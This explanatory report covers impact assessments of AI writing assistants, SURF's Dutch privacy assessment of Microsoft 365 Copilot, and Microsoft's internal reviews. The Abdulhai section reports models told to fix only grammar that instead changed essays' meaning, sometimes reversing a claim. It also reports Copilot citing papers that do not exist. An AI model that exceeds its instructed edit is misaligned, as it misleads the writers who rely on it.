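Agarwal and colleagues had 60 people in India and 58 in the United States write four short texts in English. Just over half received inline suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. On a standard measure of similarity, Indian and American texts scored 0.48 without the suggestions and 0.54 with them. A simple program could identify the writer's country 91% of the time without AI and 84% with it. For emails requesting leave, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%.

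The model's early suggestions included pizza and sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a favourite festival. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family. Another, who wrote with them, described family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

Later work suggests that the drift can also be away from Western styles. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, asked 175 employed adults in Japan and the United States to write difficult emails to a boss. Each person wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with a more indirect and apologetic AI draft. Their writing moved towards the style of whichever draft they received. Japanese participants shifted most with the direct draft, and Americans with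 the apologetic one. The researchers had picked drafts with the strongest contrast in style, so everyday shifts are probably smaller.

Some of the growing uniformity is also an improvement. Röttger and colleagues found that AI made the least confident-sounding writers seem 18 points more confident and the most confident-sounding only about three points more, which narrowed the range. Many of the less confident writers would presumably welcome the change.

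Text length can distort the usual measure of uniformity. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates how closely the lists match. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 online comments to different lengths. With one widely used model, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150 words. With another model, it hardly changed. The Indian and American texts were of similar length, so the finding about them probably stands. But an assistant that lengthens emails could appear to make them more alike even if it did not.

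Liu and Shu recommend comparing texts only with others of similar length and running a placebo test, which replaces each text with a random one of the same length and repeats the analysis. If the trend is still there, length is producing it. The team uses both checks to monitor consenting users' emails after launch.

Before launch, it uses a test that is easier to interpret. A writer's colleagues see two emails on the same subject, one by the writer and one by somebody else, and try to pick the writer's. The assistant fails if their success rate is more than five percentage points lower for emails written with it than for emails written without it.

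The assistant could instead imitate the user's old emails, but that would give it access to far more private text. Guessing a style from the user's country would be worse, since a Japanese employee of an American company may not want to write like either country's stereotype. The team prefers that the assistant follow the style of the draft on the screen, with a tone setting that the user controls.

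### Worse service for dialect and second-language writers

A writing assistant can also serve some people worse than others. Suppose it makes one error per 1,000 suggestions overall. It could be making one per 2,000 for four-fifths of its users and six per 2,000 for the rest. The overall figure would still meet a threshold of one per 1,000.

The closest evidence again comes from India, where many people write English as a second language. Agarwal and colleagues found that Indian writers accepted more suggestions than Americans (25% compared with 19% in an average task) but gained less speed from each one. They report that Indians changed a suggestion in 63.5% of tasks and Americans in 59.4%. The statistical test for this difference treats 100 resamplings of the same data as independent observations, so the small gap may be due to chance. The study did not compare dialects.

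Dialect could cause serious errors. In Indian English, to "prepone" a meeting is to move it earlier. If the rewrite button miscorrects the word to "postpone", people will turn up on the wrong day.

Some second-language writers may want the standard English that others find insulting. In the British experiment, AI assistance roughly quadrupled the odds that readers thought the writer was a native English speaker. An applicant who expects prejudice may value being seen that way more than keeping a personal voice, though participants generally disliked the idea of AI changing how readers saw their background.

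The team recruits 200 writers from each of six groups, including speakers of Indian, Nigerian and Scottish English and people whose first language is Spanish or Mandarin. All the writers complete the same tasks, and the team measures how much time they save and how often the assistant changes their meaning. Every group must save at least 80% as much time as the group that saves the most, and no group's rate of changed meanings may be more than 1.5 times the lowest group's rate. If the assistant fails either test, the alternative is to add a setting for the user's variety of English and a correction mode that leaves dialect words alone unless the user asks for standard English.

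### Leaks of confidential text

To assess the risk of leaks, the team has to trace the text through its own system, from the user's device to the company's servers, the supplier and any logs that either company keeps. The experiments on opinions and style did not measure leaks, and a published leak rate would be of limited use because leaks depend on each company's storage, permissions and contracts. A Dutch assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot examined privacy risks of this kind.

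Text could leak in several ways. The supplier's staff might read logs, the supplier might train a later model on customers' emails, or a storage error might show one customer's text to another. The most likely leak may be within a single account. If the assistant searches all of a user's files for context, it could put a figure from a confidential salary review into an email to a client, and the user might send it without noticing.

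To test for this, the team fills practice accounts with 1,000 made-up secrets, such as account numbers that exist nowhere else. It then sends 300,000 requests, some from other accounts and some from the same accounts for emails to outsiders, and searches the replies for the secrets. The assistant passes only if none appear.

The test is good for finding faults, but even a perfect result would not show that the product is safe enough at 200 million suggestions a day. By the rule of three, zero leaks in 300,000 requests would mean only that the leak rate is probably below one in 100,000, which could still allow 2,000 leaks a day.

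The design therefore matters more than the test for preventing leaks. The team proposes instead that the assistant read only the open document or email thread, so that a salary file elsewhere in the account never reaches the model. The contract forbids the supplier from training on the text and requires it to delete the text after each reply. The assistant will miss some helpful context, such as a client's previous order, which users will have to copy in themselves.

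### Invented and altered facts

An assistant can invent a fact when it has too little information, such as a delivery date the user never gave. It can also change a fact that was already right. Abdulhai and colleagues studied this second problem using 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised the essay after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three newer models with various instructions, including one to fix only the grammar.

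One student argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model given the grammar instruction changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America might not be ready, so the sentence contradicted itself.

The models' edits changed the essays more than the students' own revisions did, and mostly shifted them in a common direction. The expert's comments may have prompted changes beyond grammar, but the models generally made larger changes without them. The researchers measured changes in meaning mainly with embeddings and did not count altered facts, so the company still needs to measure how often its own assistant introduces factual errors.

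The team collects 20,000 short texts full of names, dates, amounts and negatives, and runs the grammar function on each. A program flags any difference in those details, and people read the flagged texts and a random sample of the rest. The function passes if it alters at most 12 facts or conclusions, which would show with about 95% confidence that the true error rate is below one in 1,000. The large sample reduces the chance of failing a good product. A function with a true error rate of one in 2,000 would pass about four times out of five, but would fail more than three-quarters of the time if the test used 3,000 texts and allowed no errors. The team tests inline suggestions the same way, counting invented details as errors.

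Relying on users to check the text is risky because the rate of editing in the British experiment was low, although people may be more careful with real work than in a paid study. A better alternative is to separate correcting from rewriting. The correction mode would mark each change and could not change names, numbers or negatives. The assistant would leave a blank such as "[date]" for missing details instead of guessing.

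### What makes the product hard to assess

The team cannot list every use in advance, so it tests the assistant on 12. Eight are the most common uses in the pilot, and four are rarer ones in which a mistake would do the most damage, such as job references and letters about medical appointments. Every three months, the team asks a sample of users what they have been writing and replaces uses that have become rare. This will still miss some dangerous uses, but it is much better than testing only on the friendly business emails in the company's advertising.

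Many of the effects are also small and spread across many people, so nobody has a decision to challenge. Unlike a person refused a loan, who can appeal, someone whose performance review became slightly colder after a rewrite will probably never know. The company therefore cannot rely mainly on complaints for evidence. It leaves the assistant off for a random 1% of users (100,000 people) for six months and compares consenting volunteers in that group with similar volunteers who have the assistant. The group is large enough to detect quite small differences in how they write. The company also gives recipients and people written about a way to report a problem without an account.

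The company also depends on its supplier and cannot repair the model itself. It can still test the model's replies and negotiate for a fixed version, 60 days' notice of any replacement and permission to publish test results. A small company might not get these terms. It could then keep a second supplier ready or leave out the riskiest features.

Switching suppliers would solve some problems but not others. Röttger and colleagues found almost the same average distortion with all three companies' models (8.8, 8.7 and 8.6 points). Tone varied more between models. Sakai and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's emails were less indirect and apologetic than those written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in both English and Japanese. A company that replaced one of these models with another could suddenly change the tone of millions of emails.

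Suppliers replace models so often that a full assessment each time would be impractical. The team keeps its automated tests ready to run within a day and agrees in advance which changes reopen which parts of the assessment:

| Change | What the team repeats |
| --- | --- |
| New model or version | All automated tests, and the reader experiments if tone or opinions shift |
| New standing instructions to the model | Tests for altered facts and opinions |
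| Longer inline suggestions | The opinion experiment |
| Access to more of the user's files | Leak tests and the data protection assessment |
| A new language or country | The comparison between groups of writers |
| New storage terms at the supplier | The review of where text goes |
| A fault rate above its threshold after launch | The part that covers the fault, with the feature off until it passes |

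### A sample decision record

The decision belongs to someone who can delay the launch and whose bonus does not depend on it. The team gives that person a short record for each problem, instead of one long report with a general conclusion. Unlike most published Canadian forms, each record includes the plan as it stood before the tests. It also states whether anyone had already intended to make the change. This one concerns the grammar function of the rewrite button:

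| Item | Entry (all details invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Plan on 2 March | One rewrite button. It replaces the selected text and does not mark the changes. |
| Threshold, set on 9 March | At most 12 altered facts or conclusions in 20,000 grammar corrections |
| Result on 30 March | 88 alterations. Failed. |
| First alternative | Instruct the model to preserve meaning. 63 alterations. Failed. |
| Second alternative | A separate correction mode that marks every change and locks names, numbers and negatives. 8 alterations in 20,000 new texts. Passed. |
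| Cost | The new mode corrects 9% fewer grammar mistakes, and the launch is three weeks late. |
| Objection | The head of sales wanted to launch the original button with a warning. |
| Decision on 24 April | Launch with the separate correction mode. Decided by the chief risk officer. |
| Was the change already planned? | No. The product plan and the list of known faults do not mention it before 30 March. |
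| Remaining harm | About four alterations per 10,000 corrections. At 5 million corrections a day, that is 2,000 a day, each marked on the screen. |
| Next review | 24 July, or sooner if the supplier replaces the model |

The company wrote this record itself and could have invented the March plan afterwards to make the assessment look useful. A large customer that had received the plan during contract talks could compare its copy with the record.

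## The Dutch assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Large customers can also do their own assessments. In 2024 SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. Copilot drafts emails, summarises documents and prepares presentations, and its paid version can draw on an organisation's internal files. SURF's DPIA identified four high risks, and SURF advised its members not to use the product. Microsoft then limited how long it keeps data about users and published more about what it collects. In September 2025 SURF stopped advising against all use, although two of the four risks had fallen only to medium, where they remained in May 2026.

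### How the assessors worked

SURF made the assessment with Privacy Company, a Dutch consultancy. It considered only employees and adult students because Microsoft does not offer the paid education licence to minors, according to *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024), a press release from the VO Council, the association of Dutch secondary schools. SLM, the justice ministry unit that negotiates with Microsoft, Google and Amazon for the Dutch government, did a DPIA of the same product. Microsoft answered SURF and SLM together.

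SURF's members were potential buyers with some interest in the product. SURF had coordinated a pilot at Eindhoven University of Technology and twenty other institutions since May 2024, according to *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's Copilot* in Cursor, the Eindhoven university magazine. Fifty Eindhoven employees took part. The university told its staff that SURF's advice covered only the paid product and that they could keep using the "regular" Copilot, which cannot include internal documents in its answers.

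PPC Land's trade-press article *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* covers the 217-page update of September 2025 and describes the testing. Privacy Company used Copilot on Windows, on macOS and in a browser, and intercepted the network traffic. It found 208 types of telemetry events, which are automatic messages about how someone uses a program. The assessors also examined Microsoft's reply to an access request, which lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them.

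The assessors also tested Copilot's answers. When asked about international data transfers, Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles, but all five had the same source reference, to one of the ten articles in the SharePoint file store.

The assessors graded each risk high, medium or low. The first version, 213 pages long, listed four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, according to Computable, a Dutch IT news site. The update lists two medium risks and nine low ones. Both lists have eleven entries, so the assessors probably regraded the risks without removing any. Because each risk has its own grade, a good grade on security cannot offset a bad one for false statements about people.

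### The four high risks

The security service for Dutch municipalities, IBD (2025), summarised the four high risks in a note based on the government's version of the DPIA.

One problem was that people could not properly find out what data Microsoft held about their use of Copilot. Microsoft's replies to access requests were incomplete and hard to understand, and an organisation needed an expensive licence to access the data easily.

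Microsoft had also not documented exactly which personal data it collected. It calls much of this information "required service data", which Microsoft's *Required service data* defines as data needed to provide a function and keep that function secure and up to date. The privacy settings for diagnostic data did not affect this collection. It was unclear whether Microsoft stored parts of users' prompts, the instructions they type to Copilot.

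The risk of retaining the data was that someone could identify the people it described. Microsoft replaces names with codes in this data, but a long enough record of one person's activity can reveal who the person is. Formally, Microsoft could keep the data for as long as the user remained a customer, plus 180 days, which could exceed ten years for a long-serving employee.

The last high risk was that Copilot might generate wrong or incomplete personal data and somebody would act on it. Microsoft put a warning under each answer, but the assessors thought users were still too likely to miss mistakes. They believed the chat format made Copilot seem more reliable than it was, and that Microsoft did too little to remind users that the program predicts words rather than looking up facts. Microsoft said the answers were becoming more reliable but did not share its measurements. It also did not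 adequately explain how its content filters, which block some requests and answers, took account of European human rights. A filter designed for another country's controversies might block ordinary university work.

In *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA*, a memo of 18 December 2024, the government unit SLM Rijk attributed the high risks mainly to Microsoft's lack of transparency. The remedies were therefore mostly requests for information. The assessors wanted access to the diagnostic data, full documentation of what Microsoft collected, stated retention periods and an explanation of the filters. For each of the four risks, they recommended that organisations not use Copilot until Microsoft had met the corresponding request.

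*Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's AI assistant* (Erasmus Magazine, 2025) reports that university staff and students could use the paid Copilot only with their institution's permission, which SURF advised institutions to refuse. Computable reported that SURF promised to withdraw this advice if Microsoft took suitable measures against the four risks.

The advice to government was slightly softer. SLM Rijk wrote that organisations could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the law, but that existing pilots of a manageable size could continue. Its examples of what made a pilot manageable included enough internal supervision and no uses aimed at processing personal data. IBD went a little further and qualified each of the DPIA's recommendations, so that they advised municipalities against using Copilot "for processing personal data". It reasoned that some uses, such as writing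 a short text about a public event, carry little or no risk. The qualification seems sensible, but a complete ban is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on what each employee types.

### What Microsoft promised and what it changed

In *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*, Belghmidi published a letter to SLM from Aleš Holeček, a chief technology officer at Microsoft. Microsoft (2025) links to a follow-up letter whose file name gives the date 16 December 2024, the day before SURF's DPIA. Holeček set a deadline of 4 April 2025 for action on all four risks.

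On 18 December 2024, two days after the date of the letter, SLM Rijk wrote that Microsoft had not yet made any concrete commitments. This was a fair description of most of the letter. On access requests, Holeček promised to "evaluate options" for a better format and to provide a reading guide. On accuracy, he promised mainly to discuss standards, investigate ways for customers to evaluate Copilot's output themselves, and provide "insights" into Microsoft's practices. But he made a definite commitment to keep personal data in diagnostic records for no more than 18 months, with exceptions for security and legal purposes. He also promised more detailed categories of the data Microsoft collects.

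In April 2025 de Ranitz, in *Microsoft Update*, reported for Microsoft that it had introduced its solutions ahead of the deadline and in a way that would benefit all its commercial customers. De Ranitz expected them to allow a reassessment of the high risks. SURF's update came in September:

| Risk | Grade, 2024 to 2025 | Changed in the product or data handling | Changed in documentation | Left to customers | Unresolved in September 2025 |
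| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor replies to access requests | High to low | No change reported | An explanation of the empty fields | Helping users who ask for their data | No major point |
| Unclear data collection | High to low | No change reported | Fuller descriptions of required service data | Choosing the lowest telemetry setting | No major point |
| Long retention | High to medium | A maximum of 18 months, with exceptions | The purposes for keeping the data | Deleting an account to shorten the period | Whether Microsoft needs 18 months |
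| Wrong or incomplete personal data | High to medium | A new filter for judgements about employees | Four sentences on the filter's purpose | Checking the output, training staff, restricting uses | Control over the filters, and promised interface changes |

The two risks that were downgraded to low fell largely because Microsoft gave better explanations. For example, some fields in its replies to access requests had been empty, and Microsoft explained that it collects no data for them. If that is true, Copilot was less intrusive than the assessors had feared, and the grade fell without any change to the product. A lower grade in a DPIA therefore doesn't always mean that a product has become safer. Better documentation is still useful, because a university can't judge a data flow it doesn't know about.

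The retention limit is the clearest design change. If someone had used Copilot for ten years, the maximum retention period for their oldest records fell from about ten and a half years to 18 months. The actual reduction may be smaller, because the old figure was what Microsoft's terms allowed and nobody outside the company knew how long it kept each kind of data. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) still calls 18 months excessive. Customers can shorten the period only by deleting a user's account or leaving Microsoft 365, and PPC Land reports that the assessors considered even this option theoretical.

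On accuracy, Microsoft introduced a "Workplace Harms" filter, which is supposed to stop Copilot from evaluating employees from their workplace messages. If it works, a manager who asks which team member seems least committed should not get a name. But the assessors could not tell from Microsoft's four-sentence description what counts as harmful, and customers could not adjust the filter or turn it off. Microsoft also promised to add "friction" to the interface to encourage users to check answers. It had not released these changes by September 2025, and the details were confidential.

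SURF then recommended a "cautious approach" in which institutions weigh the risks of each type of use. Privacy Company warned that the medium risks could return to high if Microsoft did too little, and SURF planned to reassess the risks after six months.

Microsoft announced the result of the reassessment on 27 May 2026. Kimmijser (2026), writing for the company in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, reports that SURF and SLM had not changed their recommendation and that both medium risks remained. Kimmijser argues that Copilot can be used in line with the legal requirement of accuracy because it supports users without deciding for them, and that users must review what it writes. Kimmijser also maintains that keeping diagnostic data for 18 months complies with the GDPR, and says this data does not include customers' own content.

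The argument about retention is a real disagreement over how much data Microsoft needs to run the service. The argument about accuracy is weaker, because telling people to check Copilot's answers does not address the assessors' objection that people fail to check them. The British experiment with political paragraphs gives the assessors some support, since writers in it seldom edited the AI's text.

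### The work left to customers

Privacy Company rates nine risks as low only if institutions take the recommended measures. Institutions have to write a policy on generative AI, choose privacy-friendly settings, decide which tasks Copilot may be used for, and monitor the quality of the results. An institution that buys the licences without taking these measures would face higher risks than those rated in the update. SLM Rijk expected the organisational measures, such as training staff and managing access to files, to take more effort than the technical ones.

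Copilot relies on an organisation's existing file permissions. If a university has accidentally left a spreadsheet of salaries open to all staff, few people may find it by browsing, but Copilot could use it to answer a question about pay. Microsoft sells tools for labelling sensitive documents, but IBD noted that they take a long time to set up and that most municipalities had not done so. IBD passed on the DPIA's simpler measure of giving no Copilot licence to anyone whose account has access to sensitive information, such as personnel files.

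Confidentiality labels can also fail. Fox News reported that from 21 January 2026, a bug in Copilot's chat function made it summarise emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders even when they had these labels. The bug affected even organisations with rules to keep automated systems away from labelled messages. An assessment can recommend such a safeguard, but only continued testing would show whether it still works after an update.

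The assessment grades each risk separately, so the grades don't show that one recommended setting makes another risk worse. Blocking Copilot's access to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, stops data from going to a service where Microsoft can use it for its own commercial purposes. But IBD warned that without Bing, Copilot gives less accurate answers based on older information. A university that follows the privacy advice therefore has more reason to worry about false statements, one of the two risks still graded medium.

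In June 2025 Microsoft published *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA*, a template for public bodies. It broadly follows a sample from the Irish data protection authority and states that customers remain responsible for their legal duties. This is legally correct, since the customer decides what to use Copilot for. It also means that each university has to answer for output from a model it cannot inspect, with filters it cannot adjust. De Ranitz describes accuracy as a "shared responsibility", but this is harder to accept because Microsoft does not share its accuracy measurements.

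Institutions have since drawn different conclusions. In September 2026 the University of Twente announced a pilot for 250 employees, although SURF still saw privacy risks. *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Kuipers, 2026) quotes the university's security chief, Henk Swaters, who referred to the thorough data protection assessment and argued that it was better to provide AI safely than to withhold it. Staff were already using other AI tools, so refusing Copilot might have sent them to products with weaker protections.

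Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences, by contrast, first offered Copilot because it came with the university's Microsoft 365 package, but later restricted it. Its IT director told van Gameren (2026), in *Ik vraag dit voor een vriend*, that the university could no longer sufficiently vouch for Copilot's safe use because its terms and features had changed. The director did not mention SURF's DPIA, and the restriction may have concerned a different version of Copilot, so this is not clear evidence that the assessment led the university to decide not to use the product.

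### Whether the assessment caused the changes

The assessment was probably the main cause of the retention limit. Holeček addressed the letter to SLM, named the DPIA, and went through the four risks in turn. He said the commitments were meant to "enable SLM to advise positively" to government bodies about adopting Copilot. Companies rarely state so directly that they are changing a product to get a better assessment. Microsoft also promised a reading guide for access requests in response to a problem SLM had raised.

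The evidence is weaker for the other changes. Holeček wrote that Microsoft was already working on its documentation of required service data, though he mentioned SLM's confusion as a reason. Kimmijser credits the Workplace Harms filter to talks with works councils (bodies that represent employees) around the world. The Dutch assessors may have added to the pressure from these councils, but Microsoft does not say so. Microsoft may also have already planned to shorten the retention period, but outsiders cannot see its internal plans. Because Microsoft made the changes for all its commercial customers, there is no unassessed version of Copilot to compare with.

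SURF and SLM had influence because they were joint buyers. SURF could not order Microsoft to do anything, but it could make a sale less likely. Microsoft would probably have sent a standard reply to a single university that complained about telemetry. Together, the two organisations advised most of the likely customers in the Dutch public sector, and they could pay for months of technical testing that few of their members could have afforded alone. This made them an accountability forum, as Metcalf and colleagues use the term.

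The threat not to buy was credible because Copilot was optional. Dutch universities had managed without it and could easily continue to do so. Giving up Microsoft's other products would be far harder. In *Kunnen universiteiten zich nog bevrijden uit de greep van big tech?*, van den Beukel quotes Natali Helberger, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, who estimated that the university depended on one American supplier for almost 90% of its technology. SURF's spokesman declined to give a figure. If Microsoft made Copilot an inseparable part of its office software, the assessors would have much less bargaining power.

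SURF is also building an alternative, SURF AI, a shared AI infrastructure for education and research. SURF (2026) announced that its members would get access from January 2027. A working alternative should strengthen SURF in later negotiations, but it also gives SURF an interest in the outcome of its assessments, since it will be assessing a competitor. Publishing the full reports helps because Microsoft and other experts can check the findings.

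Regulators seem to have had a mostly indirect influence. A university that ignored the four high risks and did not consult the data protection authority would itself have taken a legal risk. Neither Holeček's letter nor SLM's memo mentions any action by the authority over Copilot.

The negotiation could also have weakened the assessment. Holeček wrote that Microsoft expected SLM to amend its DPIA to show that the concerns had been addressed, even though Microsoft had not yet carried out most of its promises. An assessor who wanted a deal might have agreed, but the assessors twice kept two risks at medium, despite Microsoft's claim to have dealt with all four.

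### Earlier assessments of office software

The Dutch government had used this method on Microsoft before. In November 2018 the justice ministry published a DPIA of the diagnostic data that Office 2016 and Office 365 ProPlus sent to Microsoft. Rijksoverheid's *Memo stand van zaken Microsoft* (2019) reports that Office did not meet all the requirements of European data protection law. Before publication, SLM and Microsoft had agreed on an improvement plan that committed Microsoft to modifying its products. In 2019 Microsoft gave administrators new controls over the diagnostic data that Office sends.

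The government could hardly threaten to stop using Office, because its staff already depended on it, and it secured a plan before publishing that assessment. It published the Copilot assessment while the dispute was still open and advised against using the product. This put more public pressure on Microsoft than the Office approach had, and the government could do it because few people would have missed Copilot.

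In 2021, Google also agreed to terms that set stricter limits on how it used data from its Workspace software for schools, following a Dutch DPIA and a warning from the Dutch data protection authority. The regulator was more visibly involved in that case, so the buyers did not bring about the change alone.

SURF has since found 14 high privacy risks in Profit, a widely used personnel and payroll system from the smaller Dutch supplier AFAS, and AFAS is changing the software in response, according to Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF*. Assessments that lead to changes are more likely to make the news than those that a supplier ignores, so these cases do not show how often the method succeeds, but they make it less likely that Microsoft's concessions on Copilot were a coincidence.

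### Wrong text, bias and students' work

A DPIA covers inaccurate text only when the text is about an identifiable person. It would cover a reference letter in which Copilot falsely accuses a student of cheating, but not a wrong formula in a set of lecture notes, even if many students learn it. The invented papers are a borderline case, because they matter to data protection mainly when Copilot attributes them to a real scholar.

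The assessment only partly addressed bias. The assessors asked whether Microsoft's filters might block too much and whether they respected European rights. None of the four high risks concerns whether Copilot writes colder references for women or serves second-language writers worse. None covers effects on learning either, though a university might care about these more than about telemetry. SURF left institutions to decide which "work and learning tasks" they would allow Copilot for.

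SLM tried to address some of these issues with a separate Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, which examines effects on rights other than privacy. The AI Act did not require one for Copilot, but SLM wanted experience with the method. It stopped partway through because the form was poorly suited to a general-purpose system. SLM said it would first look for additional methods and for guidance from bodies such as the EU's AI Office.

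The DPIA was easier to finish because many of the data flows are the same whatever people write. An assessor can intercept the traffic once and report a result that applies to every university with the same settings. The effect on someone's rights depends much more on whether an official uses Copilot to announce a street fair or to summarise a disciplinary file. Joint assessment therefore worked best for the parts of the product that all the buyers share, but each institution still has to examine its own uses.

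SURF has asked institutions that use Copilot to send it copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data and incorrect filtering. If they do, SURF could find patterns that no single university would notice and report them to Microsoft. Many errors will still go unreported, because people often never see what Copilot has written about them.

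## Assessments inside Microsoft and an audio-streaming company

SURF could examine Copilot only after Microsoft had built it. Microsoft's own staff start assessing an AI product while they are still deciding what it should do, and they have access to plans, code and test results that the company does not share with customers. Based on timing and access alone, internal assessments should change products more than any other kind. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from Microsoft's own reports and a study of 107 assessments at an audio-streaming company.

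### Microsoft's template

Microsoft developed its *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), a 17-page form, for its product teams and released it to the public that June. Most of the questions call for a written answer, and unlike Canada's questionnaire, the form produces no score. Researchers have since tested it with students.

In the first of five sections, the team describes the system's purpose, its current and planned features, and the countries and languages it will serve. For each intended use, the team also states who will use the system, for what task and where.

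The team then fills in the second section once for each intended use. It explains how the system solves the user's problem, lists the people affected and the likely benefits and harms for each, and names who will oversee it. Three questions cover fairness: whether some groups might get worse service, whether the output affects access to things such as jobs or credit, and whether it might stereotype, demean or erase people. Finally, the team picks the descriptions that best fit the maturity of the technology, the difficulty of the task, the role of humans and the setting.

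Microsoft's examples of task difficulty happen to cover the main functions of a writing assistant. It classes spell-checking as simple, completing a user's phrase as moderately complex, and generating prose as complex, because people would struggle to agree on the best answer. Its examples of settings are less convincing. It classes a corporate workplace, "where language is professional", as moderately complex, a category for settings where unexpected situations pose little risk to people. But a rewrite that changes the meaning of a performance review could do serious harm.

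In the third section, the team records uses that law or company policy restricts, uses it did not design the system for, known limitations, and the effects of failure and misuse. It also checks whether the system could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights, since any of these triggers a "Sensitive Use" review.

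The fourth section has only two questions: what data the system needs, and whether existing datasets are suitable for training it. A team that buys a language model and does no training itself can answer "N/A" to the second, even though the supplier's training data may shape all of the product's output.

In the last section, the team gathers the harms into one table and adds "initial ideas" for reducing each one. It marks which of the 17 goals in Microsoft's internal rules apply to the system, and it must meet those goals' requirements during development. Before development begins, the team must get all the approvals its organisation requires. It updates the form at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

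The table of harms has no column for who is responsible for a mitigation measure or when it is due, so a good measure could easily go undone. Otherwise, the form is close to the open-ended kind that Selbst prefers, but outsiders rarely get to read a completed copy. In one exception, New Zealand officials used the country's freedom of information law to release a document about GovGPT, a government chatbot, that was written on Microsoft's template.

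### Where the form fits in product review

Under Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2*, the internal rules that the template supports, teams complete the assessment early, typically when they define the product's vision and requirements. If one of the three triggers applies, they report the case to the Office of Responsible AI, a central team that can set extra requirements. Generative AI products also go through a review before release, and a separate "red team" attacks the riskiest ones to find weaknesses.

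Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists impact assessments as one of six ways the company identifies risks, alongside customer feedback, outside research, red teaming, lessons from incidents and threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system). If a fault appears in several of these at once, nobody outside the company can tell which one led to the repair, so it is hard to credit the impact assessment form with any particular change.

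The form may also have become less important. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), published in September, describes a complete redesign of the internal rules. Employees now answer a small set of factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that fit their product. Microsoft's 2025 list of ways to find risks included impact assessments, but the equivalent passage in 2026 does not. It is unclear whether the new questions replace the 2022 template or come before it. Short factual questions save work on low-risk products but leave a less detailed record of the team's reasoning.

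One chapter of the redesigned rules covers AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies and deploys itself. Staff must evaluate the risks of their particular use and document the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead. Those reasons would be very useful to an outside reader, but they too go into internal records.

### How many products Microsoft reviews

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about ten every working day. It also handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases. More than 30% of these involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using other software, or similar autonomous features. Nearly 30% were custom products for particular customers. (In another passage, Microsoft applies a 30% figure for agents to the 2,500 releases instead, so it is not certain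 which group the figure describes.)

The totals were lower in 2024. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* counts more than 1,300 generative AI cases that year and says they made up 77% of Sensitive Use consultations. The share was nearly 70% in 2023, according to Maginative's trade-press article *Microsoft Releases First Annual Responsible AI Transparency Report*. The two most recent periods leave out the first half of 2025, so they don't form a continuous series.

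These figures show that Microsoft has a large review system and that generative AI now takes up much of its time. They don't show how often a review made a difference, because they don't include the number of products Microsoft changed, delayed or rejected as a result.

### Changes to Copilot and other products

Microsoft does describe individual cases, and some include specific changes:

| Product | Feature or change | What led to it, according to Microsoft | Can a customer see it? |
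| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks | Asks before it sends or modifies anything, unless the user has already given permission | Sensitive Use review and testing | Yes |
| Copilot Health, for health questions | Asks follow-up questions and favours credible medical sources | Sensitive Use review | Mostly |
| Copilot Voice, for spoken conversation | Blocks speech that differs too much from the voices on offer | Sensitive Use review and red teaming | Only by trying to make it fail |
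| Smart Impression, which drafts part of a radiology report | Is off by default, and a radiologist must approve each draft | Requirements from the Sensitive Use team | Yes |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Has a separate switch for web search | Requests from customers | Yes |

Smart Impression is the closest of these to a writing assistant and has the clearest link between a review and a design. A radiologist records the findings from a scan, and a language model drafts the "impression", a summary for the doctors who will treat the patient. The reviewers were concerned that the model might mention a finding that was not in the report. Microsoft explicitly describes the safeguards as a response to the reviewers' requirements. But it does not describe the plan before the review, so the product team may have already intended to include some of the safeguards.

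By the end of a public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with minor edits or none. Microsoft presents this as evidence of improvement. But like the log of overrides in Canada's pay offices, the acceptance rate doesn't show how closely the radiologists checked the drafts. Microsoft also had practising radiologists evaluate the drafts separately, but it reports no error rate.

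The review of Copilot Health identified the risk of answering before the user has given enough information. For example, someone who asks about calf pain may not think to mention a recent long flight, which can point to a blood clot. Microsoft designed the product to ask for missing details and had more than 250 clinicians evaluate it.

Copilot Cowork also refuses to evaluate the performance of individual employees. Microsoft describes this as one of the safeguards that followed the product's Sensitive Use review. But Copilot already had a Workplace Harms filter, which Kimmijser credits to talks with works councils, so the review may have carried over a rule that people outside Microsoft had already secured.

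By contrast, Microsoft does not attribute the switch for web search to an assessment. The product team had completed its internal reviews before launching Microsoft 365 Copilot. At launch, one setting controlled web search together with several other features. Customers who had to run the product saw a privacy problem that the reviews had not resolved, and they repeatedly asked to control web search separately. Microsoft introduced the switch in November 2024, but does not say whether the Dutch assessors were among those who asked for it.

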